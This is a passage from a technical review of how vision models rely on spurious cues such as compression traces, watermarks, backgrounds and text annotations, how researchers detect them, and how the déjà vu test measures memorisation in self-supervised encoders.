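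From these images they made three training sets of 6.4 million. The first was a random sample, in which the association (Cramér's V) between topics and combinations of manufacturer, aperture, exposure and light sensitivity was 0.255. For the second, they took each combination's images only from its 40 most frequent topics, which raised the association to 0.396. For the third, they evened out the topics within each combination, which lowered it to 0.166. The traces interfered most with ResNet-50s trained with the CLIP method on the second set, and tended to interfere least with those trained on the third. Object recognition was also best after training on the third set and worst after training on the second. The representations' accuracy in predicting the settings showed no clear pattern.

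Self-supervised encoders such as DINO are less sensitive to camera and compression traces, but still affected by them. Two crops of one photograph share the same camera and compression, so the encoder can use these traces to match them. Strong changes to colour and sharpness during training make the traces less reliable.

### Guessing the dataset

If a collection leaves its own traces, a network should be able to tell which collection an image came from. Torralba and Efros tested this with "Name That Dataset", in which a simple classifier distinguished 12 vision datasets at well above chance. *What Are We Really Measuring?* (Saleknia and Sabokrou, 2026) revisits a newer version by Liu and He, in which a network assigned images to one of three large web collections (YFCC, CC and DataComp). It was right 84.7% of the time, compared with 33% for guessing and an average of 45.4% for 20 people.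 Liu and He concluded that the network had learned general differences in content. But a network with only 7,000 weights reached 72.4%, which seems high for a task that requires understanding what is in a picture.

Saleknia and Sabokrou attribute most of the accuracy to image resolution. The three collections store images at different typical sizes, and resizing them all to 224 × 224 pixels leaves traces that depend on the original size. They tested three trained networks on artificial textures that depict nothing. The networks assigned 75% to 83% of the textures made at 100 × 100 pixels to DataComp, where that size is common. They assigned 49% to 57% of those made at 640 × 640 to CC, where that size is common.

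Two further experiments support the same conclusion. In the first, shrinking every image to 112 × 112 pixels before enlarging it to 224 × 224 reduced accuracy from 84–87% to 68–72%. In the second, networks were trained only on the difference between each image and a copy that had been shrunk to 224 × 224 and returned to its original size. They reached 88–89%, more than networks trained on the photographs themselves. Both experiments also affect the content a little, since the first removes fine detail and the difference images in the second still show outlines.

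Saleknia and Sabokrou then tried to measure differences in content alone. They grouped DINOv2 representations into three clusters without using the dataset names, and the best match between clusters and datasets was correct for 47% of images. They conclude that the collections hardly differ in content, but clustering is a weak test of this because it finds the largest differences among the images, such as people versus landscapes, and can miss smaller ones between collections. A linear probe on the same kind of representation reached 67%, although some of that accuracy may come from resolution traces that DINOv2 retains.

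The textures do show that a network can use resolution as a cue even when images have no content. So if a training set combines several sources and most pictures of one class come from a single source, the traces of that source become a cue for the class, much as a hospital's characteristic marks can become a cue for a disease.

### Removing the traces

Stojnić and colleagues tried two remedies on a ResNet-50 trained on the original ImageNet. One was stronger augmentation during training, with random colour changes, blurring and conversion to greyscale. Blurring alone reduced sensitivity to processing but had little effect on sensitivity to the camera, while using all three augmentations together reduced both.

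The other remedy works on an encoder that has already been trained. It adds one linear layer that transforms the representation, and trains this layer against a classifier that predicts the JPEG setting. The classifier is trained first. The layer is then trained to make the classifier's predictions uncertain across the settings, to push apart the representations of images that share a setting, and to keep its output close to the original representation. The two steps repeat ten times.

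| | Guessing | Ordinary training | Augmentation | Added layer | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| JPEG setting predicted | 16.7% | 37.3% | 30.7% | 31.2% | 24.7% |
| Resizing predicted | 33.3% | 63.4% | 53.1% | 56.1% | 46.9% |
| Manufacturer predicted | 11.1% | 23.8% | 21.4% | 19.4% | 18.9% |
| Object recognised | – | 78.2% | 77.3% | 77.2% | 76.5% |
| Distraction by JPEG (points) | – | 2.7 | 1.4 | 0.8 | 0.3 |
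| Distraction by resizing (points) | – | 4.2 | 1.8 | 2.3 | 0.7 |
| Distraction by camera (points) | – | 3.5 | 1.6 | 2.3 | 1.6 |

The added layer learned only from JPEG settings, but it also reduced the effects of resizing and the camera. Predictions stayed above chance even with both remedies, so some information remained. In the second column, compression changed the accuracy of this ordinary ImageNet network by less than 3 points, even in a test designed to make compression misleading.

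Augmentation raised accuracy on sketches from 26.4% to 30.0% and on artistic renditions of objects from 34.5% to 37.7%. Stojnić and colleagues link these gains to the reduced reliance on traces, but training on grey and recoloured images could improve accuracy on sketches even without that reduction. The added layer is a better test of the link because its training targeted only compression. It also improved many encoders on shifted images, especially the most sensitive encoders, though it sometimes made DINOv2 worse.

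Removing the traces isn't always desirable. Stojnić and colleagues found that networks they had trained with strong JPEG correlations were better at telling generated images from real photographs, a task for which fine pixel detail is useful.

### When one fix weakens another group

Stojnić and colleagues point out that their result contradicts Li and colleagues' finding that reducing reliance on one shortcut often strengthens another. Li and colleagues named this problem "Whac-A-Mole", after an arcade game in which hitting one mole makes another pop up.

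The clearest evidence for this effect comes from UrbanCars, a dataset that Li and colleagues built with two spurious cues. Each picture shows a city car or a country car on a city or country background, next to a second object such as a fire hydrant or a cow. The background and the second object each match the type of car in 95% of training images. The table gives accuracy for three groups, calculated from the reported gaps. "Balanced" means the researchers discarded training images until the cue no longer predicted the type of car.

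| Training set | Only background unusual | Only second object unusual | Both unusual |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | 82.3% | 86.4% | 28.4% |
| Balanced by background | 93.9% | 56.2% | 56.8% |
| Balanced by second object | 32.9% | 95.6% | 30.7% |
| Balanced by both | 66.4% | 70.8% | 64.8% |

Balancing the backgrounds made the network much worse on cars with an unusual second object. *Peel, Don't Whack* (Alavi, 2026) shows that this can happen without the network relying more on that object. In the paper's linear model, the core feature adds to the score for the correct class, and each cue adds to the score when it agrees with the label and subtracts from it when it does not. The answer is right if the total is positive.

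Suppose the core feature contributes 2 to the score, the background 1.5 and the second object 3. A car with a usual background but an unusual second object scores 2 + 1.5 − 3 = 0.5 and is classified correctly. If training then removes the influence of the background, the score becomes 2 − 3 = −1 and the car is misclassified. The weight on the second object has not changed, but the background no longer offsets it. When both cues are unusual, the score improves from −2.5 to −1. Alavi proves that worst-group accuracy in this model never falls as training removes more cues.

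The UrbanCars results fit this account well. After balancing by background, the network was about equally accurate on cars with an unusual second object whether or not the background was unusual. Accuracy on images with both cues unusual rose from 28% to 57%. But the theory assumes that a fix makes a cue uninformative and changes nothing else, which is not true of every method. CutMix, an augmentation that pastes a rectangle from one training image into another, lowered accuracy on images with both cues unusual to about 10%.

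On ImageNet, the evidence for Whac-A-Mole is weaker. Training a new last layer on images with altered textures increased the watermark's benefit for cartons from 30 to 36 points, but that is a difference of three photographs. For their own solution, Li and colleagues trained a separate last layer for each kind of alteration and combined the layers' outputs according to the type of image. This reduced both the watermark's benefit, to 10 points, and reliance on backgrounds.

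The two findings may conflict less than they seem. Compression, resizing and camera traces all lie in fine pixel detail, so one treatment can weaken several of them together or, in Alavi's terms, a single edit can cover many cues. A street scene and a fire hydrant share no such detail, so making a network ignore one does not make it ignore the other. Stojnić and colleagues also measured only other invisible traces and general accuracy on shifted images, so an encoder treated with their method could still rely on backgrounds or watermarks as much as before.

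## Finding spurious cues nobody listed in advance

ImageNet-9 and the watermark insertion tests measure reliance on cues that researchers already suspected. Nobody could prepare such a test for every object that might appear alongside one of ImageNet's 1,000 classes. Other methods therefore start from the trained model and look for the patterns that contribute most to its output. A person, or sometimes a simple rule, then decides which of these patterns belong to the object being classified.

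### Salient ImageNet

Singla and Feizi (2021), in *Salient ImageNet*, inspected the 2,048 neurons in the last layer of a ResNet-50 before the class scores. They chose an adversarially trained network, meaning one that learned from images with small changes designed to mislead it. Neurons in such networks often respond to patterns that people can recognise. The search had three steps:

- For each class, they took the images that the network assigned to it and multiplied each neuron's average output by its weight in the class score. They kept the five neurons with the largest results.
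- They showed each neuron to five workers on Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks. The workers saw the five images that activated the neuron most, heatmaps of the pixels it responded to, and copies of the images altered to activate it more strongly.
- The workers said whether the pattern was part of the main object, a separate object or the background. The majority answer decided whether the neuron counted as core or spurious for that class.

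This gave 1,160 pairs of a class and a neuron across 232 classes. The workers judged 160 pairs spurious, from 93 classes. For "space bar", "miniskirt" and "seatbelt", all five neurons were spurious. *Core Risk Minimization using Salient ImageNet* (2022) extended the search to all 1,000 classes and found 630 spurious pairs out of 5,000, with at least one in each of 357 classes.

Five images might not represent what a neuron responds to in general. For each spurious neuron, Singla and Feizi therefore took the 65 images in the class that activated it most, and asked workers to compare the top five of these with the bottom five. For 152 of the 160 neurons, most workers said the heatmaps highlighted the same thing in both sets. In the extension to all classes, 87% of the spurious neurons passed this check, compared with 96% of the core ones.

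To test whether an ordinary ResNet-50 relied on the same patterns, they added noise to the highlighted pixels only. The network classified 95.4% of drakes (male ducks) correctly. Noise on any of the spurious regions, such as the water, lowered this accuracy by at least 41.5 percentage points, while noise on a core region, such as the head, lowered it by at most 4.6. In 34 of the 93 classes, noise on some spurious region lowered accuracy by at least 20 points more than noise on some core region. This criterion is lenient because one unimportant core region is enough to meet it.

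Singla and Feizi note that their method may miss cues that have no specific location in the image, such as a person's gender. The same should apply to traces left by compression or the camera, which are spread over the whole picture.

### Cues that trigger a class on their own

In *Spurious Features Everywhere*, Neuhaus, Augustin and colleagues (2022) looked for harmful spurious cues, which they define as those that are enough to trigger a class when the object is absent. A network can respond to water, for example, but the cue is harmful only if water alone can trigger the class "drake".

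Neuhaus and colleagues also inspected combinations of neurons instead of single neurons. The score for class k is a constant plus a sum over neurons, Σ_j w_kj φ_j(x), where φ_j(x) is the output of neuron j for image x and w_kj is its weight. The team computed the products w_kj φ_j(x) for all training images of the class and used principal component analysis to find the directions along which these products varied most. The class score is then a constant plus one contribution from each direction.

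A direction can combine many neurons, so it can single out a subset of the class, such as hummingbirds at a feeder, which is visible in about 15% of ImageNet's hummingbird training images. Inspecting the top five neurons had not revealed the feeder, because those neurons all responded to similar images.

For each of the 128 directions with the most variance, the researchers started from a plain grey image and changed it to increase that direction's contribution. They kept the ten directions whose generated images the network assigned to the class with the most confidence. A person then marked a direction as spurious if the generated image, the most strongly activating training images and the heatmaps all showed something other than the object. This review took about 13 hours for all 1,000 classes. A second person checked the 337 marked directions, which left 322 cues in 233 classes.

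To confirm their findings on real photographs, Neuhaus and colleagues ranked the 9 million pictures in OpenImages, a public collection, by each direction's contribution and picked out those that showed the cue without the object. Four classifiers, three of them ordinary ImageNet models, labelled bird feeders as hummingbirds, graffiti as freight cars and eucalyptus plants as koalas. They even labelled bees on a feeder as hummingbirds, although ImageNet has a class for bees.

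The researchers built Spurious ImageNet from such photographs, with 75 for each of 100 cues. A model's score is the probability that it assigns the class a higher probability for a photograph of the class than for a picture of the cue alone. A model that did not rely on the cues would score 1.

| Model | Training | Score |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, adversarially trained | ImageNet | 0.630 |
| ConvNeXt-L | ImageNet | 0.803 |
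| ViT-B | ImageNet | 0.850 |
| ConvNeXt-L | Larger ImageNet, then the common version | 0.910 |
| ViT-B | Larger ImageNet, then the common version | 0.917 |
| ViT-L/14 | CLIP, then ImageNet | 0.912 |

A score of 0.80 means that in one comparison out of five, the model gives the higher probability to the picture without the object. The larger ImageNet has separate classes for some of the cues, including feeders and eucalyptus, which may explain part of the improvement.

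These scores do not measure how often a feeder would fool a model in ordinary use, because each picture had to fool at least two of the four classifiers to enter the dataset. One of the four was the adversarially trained ResNet-50, so its score is probably too low compared with the others.

Neuhaus and colleagues also tried subtracting a spurious direction's contribution from the class score whenever that contribution was positive, which requires no retraining. This raised the adversarially trained ResNet-50's score to 0.763, but the ordinary models in their main comparison gained at most 0.025.

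### Explaining the similarity of two images

Both searches explain class scores, which a self-supervised encoder does not produce until someone adds a classifier. *The Clever Hans Effect in Unsupervised Learning* (Kauffmann, Dippel and colleagues, 2024) examines such encoders with BiLRP, which explains why two images have similar representations.

BiLRP builds on layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP), which divides one output of a network among the regions of the image. LRP works backwards from the output and, at each layer, splits a neuron's share among its inputs in proportion to what they contributed. The similarity of two images x and x′ is the dot product of their representations, Σ_k Φ_k(x) Φ_k(x′). If LRP assigns r_ik of the number Φ_k(x) to region i, and r′_jk of Φ_k(x′) to region j, then the contribution of this pair of regions to the similarity is

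c_ij = Σ_k r_ik × r′_jk.

For example, suppose one number in the representation is 2 for one X-ray and 3 for another, which adds 2 × 3 = 6 to their similarity. LRP assigns 1.5 of the 2 and 2 of the 3 to a written label in the corner, and the rest to the lungs. The pair of labels then accounts for 1.5 × 2 = 3, or half of the 6. The two pairs of lungs account for 0.5 × 1 = 0.5, and the pairings of one X-ray's label with the other's lungs account for the remaining 2.5.

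### COVID in chest X-rays

Kauffmann and colleagues applied BiLRP to PubMedCLIP, a CLIP model further trained on radiology images and their captions. To imitate the early pandemic, when X-rays of COVID patients were scarce, they combined 2,597 pre-pandemic X-rays from a US National Institutes of Health (NIH) collection with 342 X-rays with COVID and 193 without from a GitHub collection assembled from many places.

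A linear classifier on the frozen encoder reached a balanced accuracy (the average of its accuracies on positive and negative images) of 88.6%. It classified every NIH image in the test set correctly. On the GitHub images, its balanced accuracy was 75.2%, and it wrongly labelled 10 of the 25 images from patients without COVID as positive. With only 25 such images, this 40% error rate has a 95% confidence interval of roughly 23% to 59%.

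BiLRP attributed the similarity between pairs of COVID-positive X-rays to written annotations that appeared in both. LRP maps of the classifier also highlighted annotations, and those that counted against COVID were in the upper right corner. The researchers suggest that the GitHub negatives were misclassified because their annotations differed from those on the NIH images, which made up 94% of the negative training examples.

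The error rate alone does not show that text caused the errors. In the training set, 62% of the GitHub images and none of the NIH images were COVID-positive, so anything that revealed the source would have helped to predict the label. Camera or compression traces could have led to the same errors. The encoder's representations clustered more by source than by disease, but Kauffmann and colleagues report no test on X-rays with the annotations removed, so the evidence for text specifically comes from the maps.

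### Trucks and fish

One test on ordinary photographs compared four ResNet-50 encoders. These were CLIP, SimCLR, Barlow Twins and an encoder trained on ImageNet labels. SimCLR and Barlow Twins are self-supervised and learn by matching crops. Each encoder had one linear classifier for eight kinds of truck and another for sixteen kinds of fish.

| Encoder | Trucks | Trucks with added logo | Fish | Fish with people | Fish without people |
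|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP | 85.0% | 80.5% | 86.5% | 83.8% | 82.5% |
| SimCLR | 74.8% | 74.5% | 82.2% | 78.6% | 78.4% |
| Barlow Twins | 80.2% | 80.2% | 83.1% | 75.6% | 81.1% |
| ImageNet labels | 83.8% | 83.2% | 86.2% | 84.2% | 81.9% |

BiLRP attributed CLIP's similarity between two photographs of garbage trucks to a small written logo in the lower left corner, whereas for SimCLR and Barlow Twins it highlighted the trucks. The researchers then added a similar logo to all 400 test photographs. CLIP's accuracy fell by 4.5 percentage points, or 18 photographs, while that of the other encoders hardly changed. More than half of CLIP's errors on these images were other trucks misclassified as garbage trucks, compared with less than 15% for each of the other encoders. Because only the logo had changed, this is good evidence that BiLRP had correctly identified a cue CLIP was using.

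Photographs of some fish, such as coho salmon, often show the person who caught them holding them. In pairs of these photographs, BiLRP highlighted the person's face for CLIP and the person's body for SimCLR and Barlow Twins. To test whether the models relied on this cue, Kauffmann and colleagues selected the photographs with people and reweighted the classes so that a person's presence no longer made particular species more likely.

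These drops in accuracy are harder to interpret than those for trucks. The encoder trained on labels scored below its overall accuracy both on images with people and on images without them. This can happen only if the weighting of the classes changed, so part of each drop may come from that change. SimCLR was equally accurate with and without people, and only Barlow Twins did clearly worse with them.

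When SimCLR and Barlow Twins misclassified photographs with people, over 70% of their wrong answers were among the six classes whose photographs most often include people, compared with 55% for the encoder trained on labels.

The paper traces these differences to the training objectives. A person in the middle of a photograph appears in most crops, so an encoder can match the crops by the person, and there is little need to represent the fish. A logo in the corner is less useful for this. Caption matching, in contrast, favours representing both faces and text. Kauffmann and colleagues conclude that the learning method contributes more to these cues than the data does. However, CLIP was also trained on different images from the other encoders, so the comparison does not show whether the text cues come from its training method or its data.

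Switching off the channels that responded most to text in an early layer of CLIP reduced the model's reliance on logos. With five channels off, accuracy was 85.2% on the original truck images and 85.0% on those with logos. With twenty off, it fell to 81.2% on both.

The study also covered industrial inspection, in which a detector learns from flawless products and flags whatever looks different. LRP showed that one detector, which compared images pixel by pixel, relied partly on fine noise. When the researchers resized the test images with a better method, which removes such noise, the share of defects the detector missed rose from 4% to 26%. PatchCore, which compares patches using a pre-trained network, also got worse. Its F1 score, which reflects both missed defects and false alarms, fell from 0.92 to 0.85. Blurring all images in training and testing raised the score to 0.96.

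### Removing patches from a vision transformer

A simpler way to find out whether part of an image affects a model's prediction is to remove it and run the model again. With a convolutional network, researchers have to fill the hole with something, and the filling can itself change the prediction. *Token-Based Detection of Spurious Correlations in Vision Transformers* (Kang, Anzaku and colleagues, 2025) gives an example in which masking parts of a photograph of a corgi made a ResNet-50 classify it as a doormat. With a vision transformer, researchers can delete a patch without replacing it.

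Kang and colleagues used transformers that divide an image into 196 patches. They deleted one patch at a time and recorded how much the probability of the correct class fell, which they call the patch's influence. They then used the boxes that people had drawn around the objects in ImageNet to calculate two ratios:

- the average ratio: average influence outside the box divided by average influence inside it
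- the maximum ratio: largest influence outside the box divided by largest influence inside it

Suppose a model gives the correct class a probability of 90%. Deleting the most influential patch inside the box around the bird lowers this to 84%, and deleting the most influential patch outside it, which contains part of a watermark, lowers it to 78%. The maximum ratio, which divides the largest drop outside the box by the largest drop inside, is 12/6 = 2, which suggests a spurious cue. If the average drop is 0.1 points outside the box and 0.4 points inside, the average ratio is only 0.25, because the many unimportant background patches lower the outside average.

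The researchers compared three models with the same architecture, one trained with labels and two with self-supervised methods (DINO and MAE). They left out images in which the box covered more than 160 patches.

| | Labels | DINO | MAE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum ratio, images all three models got right | 0.64 | 0.35 | 0.68 |
| Average ratio, images all three models got right | 0.54 | 0.33 | 0.61 |
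| Maximum ratio, images at least one model got wrong | 0.94 | 0.83 | 0.84 |
| Average ratio, images at least one model got wrong | 0.51 | 0.44 | 0.49 |

On the images that all three models classified correctly, DINO depended least on patches outside the box. Kang and colleagues think its teacher–student training passes on mostly useful features, but they did not test this. The higher maximum ratios in the third row do not show that spurious cues caused the errors, because the method measures support for the correct class and does not identify what supported a wrong answer.

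The maximum ratio also depends on the object's size. If influence were unrelated to the object and the box covered 20 of the 196 patches, the most influential patch would lie outside the box 90% of the time. Small objects did have higher maximum ratios in all three models. This makes comparing classes risky, but it does not affect comparisons of models on the same images.

Deleting single patches may also overstate the influence of small cues. If a bird covers thirty patches, the model can usually do without any one of them, while a small logo may have no substitute. The method could then rank the logo above every part of the bird, even if the bird as a whole matters more.

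A bounding box is also a crude boundary. The box around a diagonal object contains a lot of background, and ImageNet's annotators drew boxes inconsistently, covering a few plants in one photograph of rapeseed and the whole field in another. Kang and colleagues repeated the analysis with precise outlines for some of the images. The ratios usually changed by less than 0.05, but more for diagonal or thin objects.

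Among the correctly classified images, "ping-pong ball", "puck" and "space bar" had the three highest maximum ratios for every model. All three are small objects in typical surroundings. The result for "space bar" agrees with Singla and Feizi, whose workers judged all five of the class's neurons spurious. But a space bar is part of a keyboard, so it is debatable whether the other keys are a spurious cue.

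### Concept circuits

In two studies from 2026, researchers tried to find spurious cues without having a person inspect every candidate. Chen, Li and Peng (2026), in *"World Knowledge" in the Weights*, trained a second network, a cross-layer transcoder, to imitate part of the computation in a vision transformer. For any image, only a few of the transcoder's units are active, which encourages each unit to represent one recognisable pattern, or concept. The connections between concepts have the same weights for every image. Chen and colleagues call the graph of concepts and connections a concept circuit.

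Large weights sometimes connect unrelated concepts, so the researchers multiplied each weight by how often the two concepts are active together. To check the result, they took the ten most important concepts for each of 50 ImageNet classes and replaced their activity with its average. CLIP's accuracy fell from 60% to 22%, while replacing ten random concepts did not lower it. The effect was smaller for a transformer trained on labels (70% to 44%) and for DINO (76% to 62%).

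To find spurious cues, Chen and colleagues start with the concept that most affects a class's score, then look for other concepts that are strongly connected to it but rarely active in pictures of that class. This method identified graffiti for "freight car" and bird feeders for "hummingbird". Neuhaus and colleagues had already found both cues, so they are a useful check on the method. Chen and colleagues do not report how many false alarms it produced.

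The rule also assumes that spurious cues are rare among pictures of the class. Feeders are rare, but water is behind almost every waterbird in the Waterbirds training set, so the rule would treat it as legitimate evidence. Chen and colleagues combined pictures from three datasets to avoid the bias of any one, but that would not help with a correlation that exists in the world, because all three datasets would contain it. The rule could also mistakenly flag a core feature that is visible in only a few pictures.

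Another experiment with concept circuits on Waterbirds compared the circuits for images with water backgrounds to those for images with land backgrounds, then switched off every concept that appeared in only one of the two. For a linear probe on CLIP, accuracy on waterbirds on land rose from 48% to 71%, while accuracy on landbirds on land fell from 98% to 95%. This repair requires background labels, so someone has to know about the cue already. The paper does not report results for landbirds on water.

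### Comparing captions of top-ranked images

*SPELUNKA* (Parent, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) looks for spurious cues in the output of image-text models instead of their internal workings. One model captions every image in a collection, and another extracts the things each caption mentions, such as "smiling" or "brick wall". The model under test then ranks the images by how well they match a query, such as "person". If smiling people are more common among the top-ranked images than in the whole collection, the model associates smiling with "person".

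Errors in the captions need not reverse the result. Suppose a share p of the images show a smile, and the captioner mentions a smile for a share α of these and a share β of the others. The share of captions that mention a smile is then β + (α − β)p. The observed difference between the top-ranked images and the whole collection is therefore (α − β) times the true difference, and has the same sign whenever α is larger than β. For example, with α = 60% and β = 10%, true shares of 50% and 30% appear as 35% and 25%.

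This argument assumes that the captioner makes errors at the same rates in the top-ranked images as elsewhere. That assumption may not hold if the captioner shares a bias with the model under test. For instance, both might respond to conspicuous smiles and miss subtle ones. Parent and colleagues got broadly similar results with three captioners, but those could share biases too.

In one dataset of faces, Asian women were 18.7 percentage points more common among the images that the model AIMv2 ranked highest for "person" than in the whole dataset. The difference was 16.9 points for Asian men and 12.3 points for smiling people. When the researchers repeated the test on a second face dataset, 14 of 15 associations across several models had the same direction. This suggests that most of the associations come from the models rather than from one dataset, although some were very small in the second.

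Parent and colleagues also tested whether the associations they found could predict which images rank in the top 5%. For each query, they gave a classifier each image's similarity to the 16 most strongly associated words. On average, the classifier scored a top-ranked image higher than one outside the top 5% 93% of the time. The same model computed both the similarities and the ranking, which weakens this evidence.

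The method was less informative on Waterbirds. It extracted words such as "water" and "forest" from the captions, which shows that the captions describe backgrounds but not that the tested model relies on them. A person also still has to decide whether an association the method finds is spurious and whether it does any harm.

### Checking an explanation by editing the image

The main objection to many of these methods is that attribution maps, which are meant to show the pixels that determined an output, can look plausible even when they are wrong. Kang and colleagues cite a 2018 study by Adebayo and others in which some methods produced convincing maps for networks with random weights. Those networks had learned nothing, so the maps must have reflected the image or the method.

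Different methods can also disagree about the same model. Kang and colleagues recalculated their ratios with Grad-CAM, a common attribution method that Neuhaus and colleagues used for their heatmaps. On correctly classified images, the correlation with the results from deleting patches was between 0.20 and 0.33 for the maximum ratio and below 0.1 for the average ratio. When Kang and colleagues masked the 20 patches that each method rated most important, the probability of the correct class for the model trained on labels fell by 11 points with Grad-CAM's patches and by 20 with those from their own method. That comparison favours their method, which selects patches by a very similar test, but the low correlations are a problem for anyone who relies on a single map.

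Bender, Kunz and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Fast and Disentangled Counterfactuals for Visual Foundation Models*, add that in user studies, maps helped people judge a model's decisions no better than the most similar training images did. They also object to interpreting a neuron or concept by the images that activate it most, because the neuron or concept may respond strongly to a cue and still have no effect on the decision.

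A counterfactual edit changes one thing in an image to check whether the classifier changes its answer. One method makes these edits with an image generator trained to reconstruct pictures from an encoder's representations. A dictionary divides the representation into thousands of directions, each of which should correspond to one visual property. The method moves an image's representation along one direction, generates the new picture and gives it to the classifier. An edit counts only if the answer changes and the new picture differs in the intended property.

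Bender and colleagues tested a linear probe on DINOv3 that distinguishes freight cars from passenger cars. When they browsed the dictionary by the most strongly activating images, the most prominent direction was "trains", which doesn't distinguish the two. When they instead ranked the directions by successful edits, they found two spurious cues, rail tracks and graffiti. Neuhaus and colleagues had already reported the graffiti, but the tracks were new. The tracks direction changed the classifier's prediction in 40 verified edits. Further training with edited images raised average accuracy across the combinations of car type and tracks from 96.4% to 97.2%, which removed about a fifth of the errors.

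An edit is stronger evidence than a map because it tests the classifier's response directly, but the generator may change more than intended. The direction labelled "tracks", for example, produces a central view down a receding track, so the camera angle may affect the classifier as much as the rails do. Real photographs of the cue without the object avoid this problem, but they can be hard to find. OpenImages contained so few hummingbird feeders that Neuhaus and colleagues had to search Flickr for more.

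## Testing whether a model remembers a particular image

Attribution maps and edited images can show that a model uses a patch of water to recognise a bird, but not whether it learned to do so from many photographs or from a single one. The déjà vu test (Meehan et al., 2023) distinguishes these cases by comparing the model with a reference model that was not trained on that photograph.

### The déjà vu test

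Meehan and colleagues used ImageNet because people have drawn boxes around the objects in 456,567 of its 1,281,167 training images. They made three sets:

- set A, on which they trained the target model
- set B, on which they trained a reference model in the same way
- a public set of 500,000 labelled images, on which neither model trained

They tested only photographs with boxes, and each of these was in A or B but not both. (For larger training sets they added images without boxes, and some of those went to both models.) For each test photograph in A, the procedure is:

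1. Cut out the largest rectangle that does not touch any box. Skip the photograph if this crop is smaller than 100 × 100 pixels.
2. Compute the target model's representations of the crop and of every public image.
3. Find the 100 public images whose representations are closest to that of the crop.
4. Take the most common label among these 100 images as the model's answer.

If the model has memorised that a patch of water belongs with a particular dam, its representation of the water will be close to its representations of other dams. The test uses labels only from the public images.

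The researchers then repeat these steps with the reference model. A and B come from the same collection, so both models can learn that a basketball court usually goes with a basketball. If the target model still does better than the reference model across many photographs, the likely reason is memorisation. Meehan and colleagues also swap the roles of the two models and average the results.

In the theory of Bombari and Mondelli, the reference model trains on every image except the one being tested, so testing 100,000 images would take 100,000 reference models. The déjà vu test needs only one reference model, because that model trains on none of the test photographs from A.

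### Four outcomes

Each photograph has one of four outcomes, depending on which models name the object correctly. The photograph might show a dam, for example, while the crop shows only water.

| Target model's answer | Reference model's answer | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Dam | Something else | Memorised |
| Dam | Dam | Correlated |
| Something else | Dam | Misrepresented |
| Something else | Something else | Unassociated |

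Meehan and colleagues tested such a photograph with two SimCLR models. The target model placed the water close to public images of dams. The reference model placed it close to images of other things found in water, such as sea turtles and submarines, so the photograph counts as memorised. In another photograph of a dam, the crop included a type of concrete structure common in pictures of dams. Both models predicted "dam", so that photograph counts as correlated. The researchers picked these examples because the two models' confidence differed or agreed strongly, so most cases are probably less clear.

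A photograph can also be classed as memorised by chance. The size of the misrepresented group shows how often this happens, because without memorisation the two models would be interchangeable, and each would be the only one to answer correctly about equally often. Meehan and colleagues trained models with VICReg, a self-supervised method that matches crops, for 1,000 epochs (passes through the training set). More than 15% of the photographs were classed as memorised and fewer than 5% as misrepresented. Up to 5 percentage points of the memorised share may therefore be due to chance, so they conclude that VICReg memorised at least 10% of its training set.

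The déjà vu score is the target model's accuracy minus the reference model's accuracy. Both models are right on the correlated photographs, so these cancel out, and the score equals the memorised share minus the misrepresented share. If 15% of photographs are memorised, 5% misrepresented and 10% correlated, the target model is right on 25% and the reference model on 15%, so the score is 10 points.

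Most of the published scores cover only the 20% of photographs on which a model is most confident. A model is confident about a photograph when the 100 public images nearest to it mostly have the same label. Each model selects its own 20%, so the two accuracies come from partly different photographs. This makes the score higher than the share of photographs memorised, because the score also depends on how well confidence predicts which photographs are memorised.

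The VICReg target model was right nearly 95% of the time on its most confident 1% of predictions, whereas guessing would be right 0.1% of the time. Not all of this accuracy is due to memorisation. The gap between the two models peaked at a little over 30 points, at around the most confident 20% of predictions, so the reference model must also have been right on more than half of its own most confident 1%.

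Some models retained details that the labels do not include. ImageNet has one class for badgers, but for crops from four badger photographs, the nearest public images showed the correct species, European in two cases and American in the other two. The crops contained no sign of a badger, and the reference model found neither species. Meehan and colleagues chose the four photographs by hand from those with the most confident predictions, so these examples show that such memorisation is possible but not how common it is.

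To exploit this, an attacker needs access to the model and part of the original photograph. Meehan and colleagues acknowledge that the exact pixels are harder to get than the snippet of text that can make a language model repeat its training data.

### How training affects the score

Longer training increased memorisation. With 300,000 training images, VICReg's déjà vu score rose from under 10 points after 250 epochs to over 30 after 1,000.

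The usual check for overfitting, which compares a linear probe's accuracy on the training images with its accuracy on new ones, did not reveal this. The gap between the two changed by only a few points over the same period. Increasing the training set from 100,000 to 500,000 images shrank the gap by more than half but left the déjà vu score about the same. The check probably misses this memorisation because the probe classifies whole photographs, and when the dam itself is visible, remembering which patch of water belongs to it adds little.

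The training objective also affected the score, which was 8.0 points for BYOL (another method that matches crops), 8.9 for training with labels, 10.0 for SimCLR, 14.5 for DINO, and over 30 for both Barlow Twins and VICReg. Linear probes on the five self-supervised encoders all had between 54% and 60% accuracy on ImageNet, so an encoder's accuracy is a poor guide to how much it has memorised.

Even within one training method, a single setting can greatly change how much a model memorises. VICReg's loss has a weight for the term that makes crops of the same photograph match. The value its developers recommend, 25, gave nearly the highest déjà vu score. Higher values reduced the score substantially but hardly changed the probe's accuracy. Meehan and colleagues do not claim to know why some settings lead to so much more memorisation than others.

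Larger networks memorised more. The score was higher for ResNet-50 and ResNet-101 than for ResNet-18 and ResNet-34, and the trend was similar but weaker for vision transformers.

All these scores come from the output of the projector, a few extra layers that self-supervised training places on top of the encoder. The loss applies directly to this output, so memorisation of crops should be strongest there. People who reuse an encoder normally discard the projector. Doing so removed almost all of the measured memorisation for VICReg, but much less for SimCLR, which has a shorter projector. SimCLR's encoder scored about as high as its projector, and the crop of water still led to dams. A score near zero doesn't guarantee that an encoder has memorised nothing, as the researchers could still reconstruct some training images from encoders with low scores.

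Meehan and colleagues also fine-tuned a VICReg model for 20 epochs to classify its own training images. The score fell at first, began to rise after five epochs, and ended almost as high as it started. Because fine-tuning used the same images, now with labels, the later rise may be new memorisation. The experiment therefore does not show how fine-tuning on different images would affect the old memorisation.

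### Testing CLIP with captions

CLIP's training images often show many objects, so there may be no single foreground object to infer. Jayaraman, Guo and Chaudhuri (2024), in *Déjà vu Memorization in Vision–Language Models*, therefore start from the caption, which leaves out most of what a picture shows. One photograph's caption describes workers in a commercial kitchen but doesn't mention the ketchup bottle, soda can and apron that are also in the picture.

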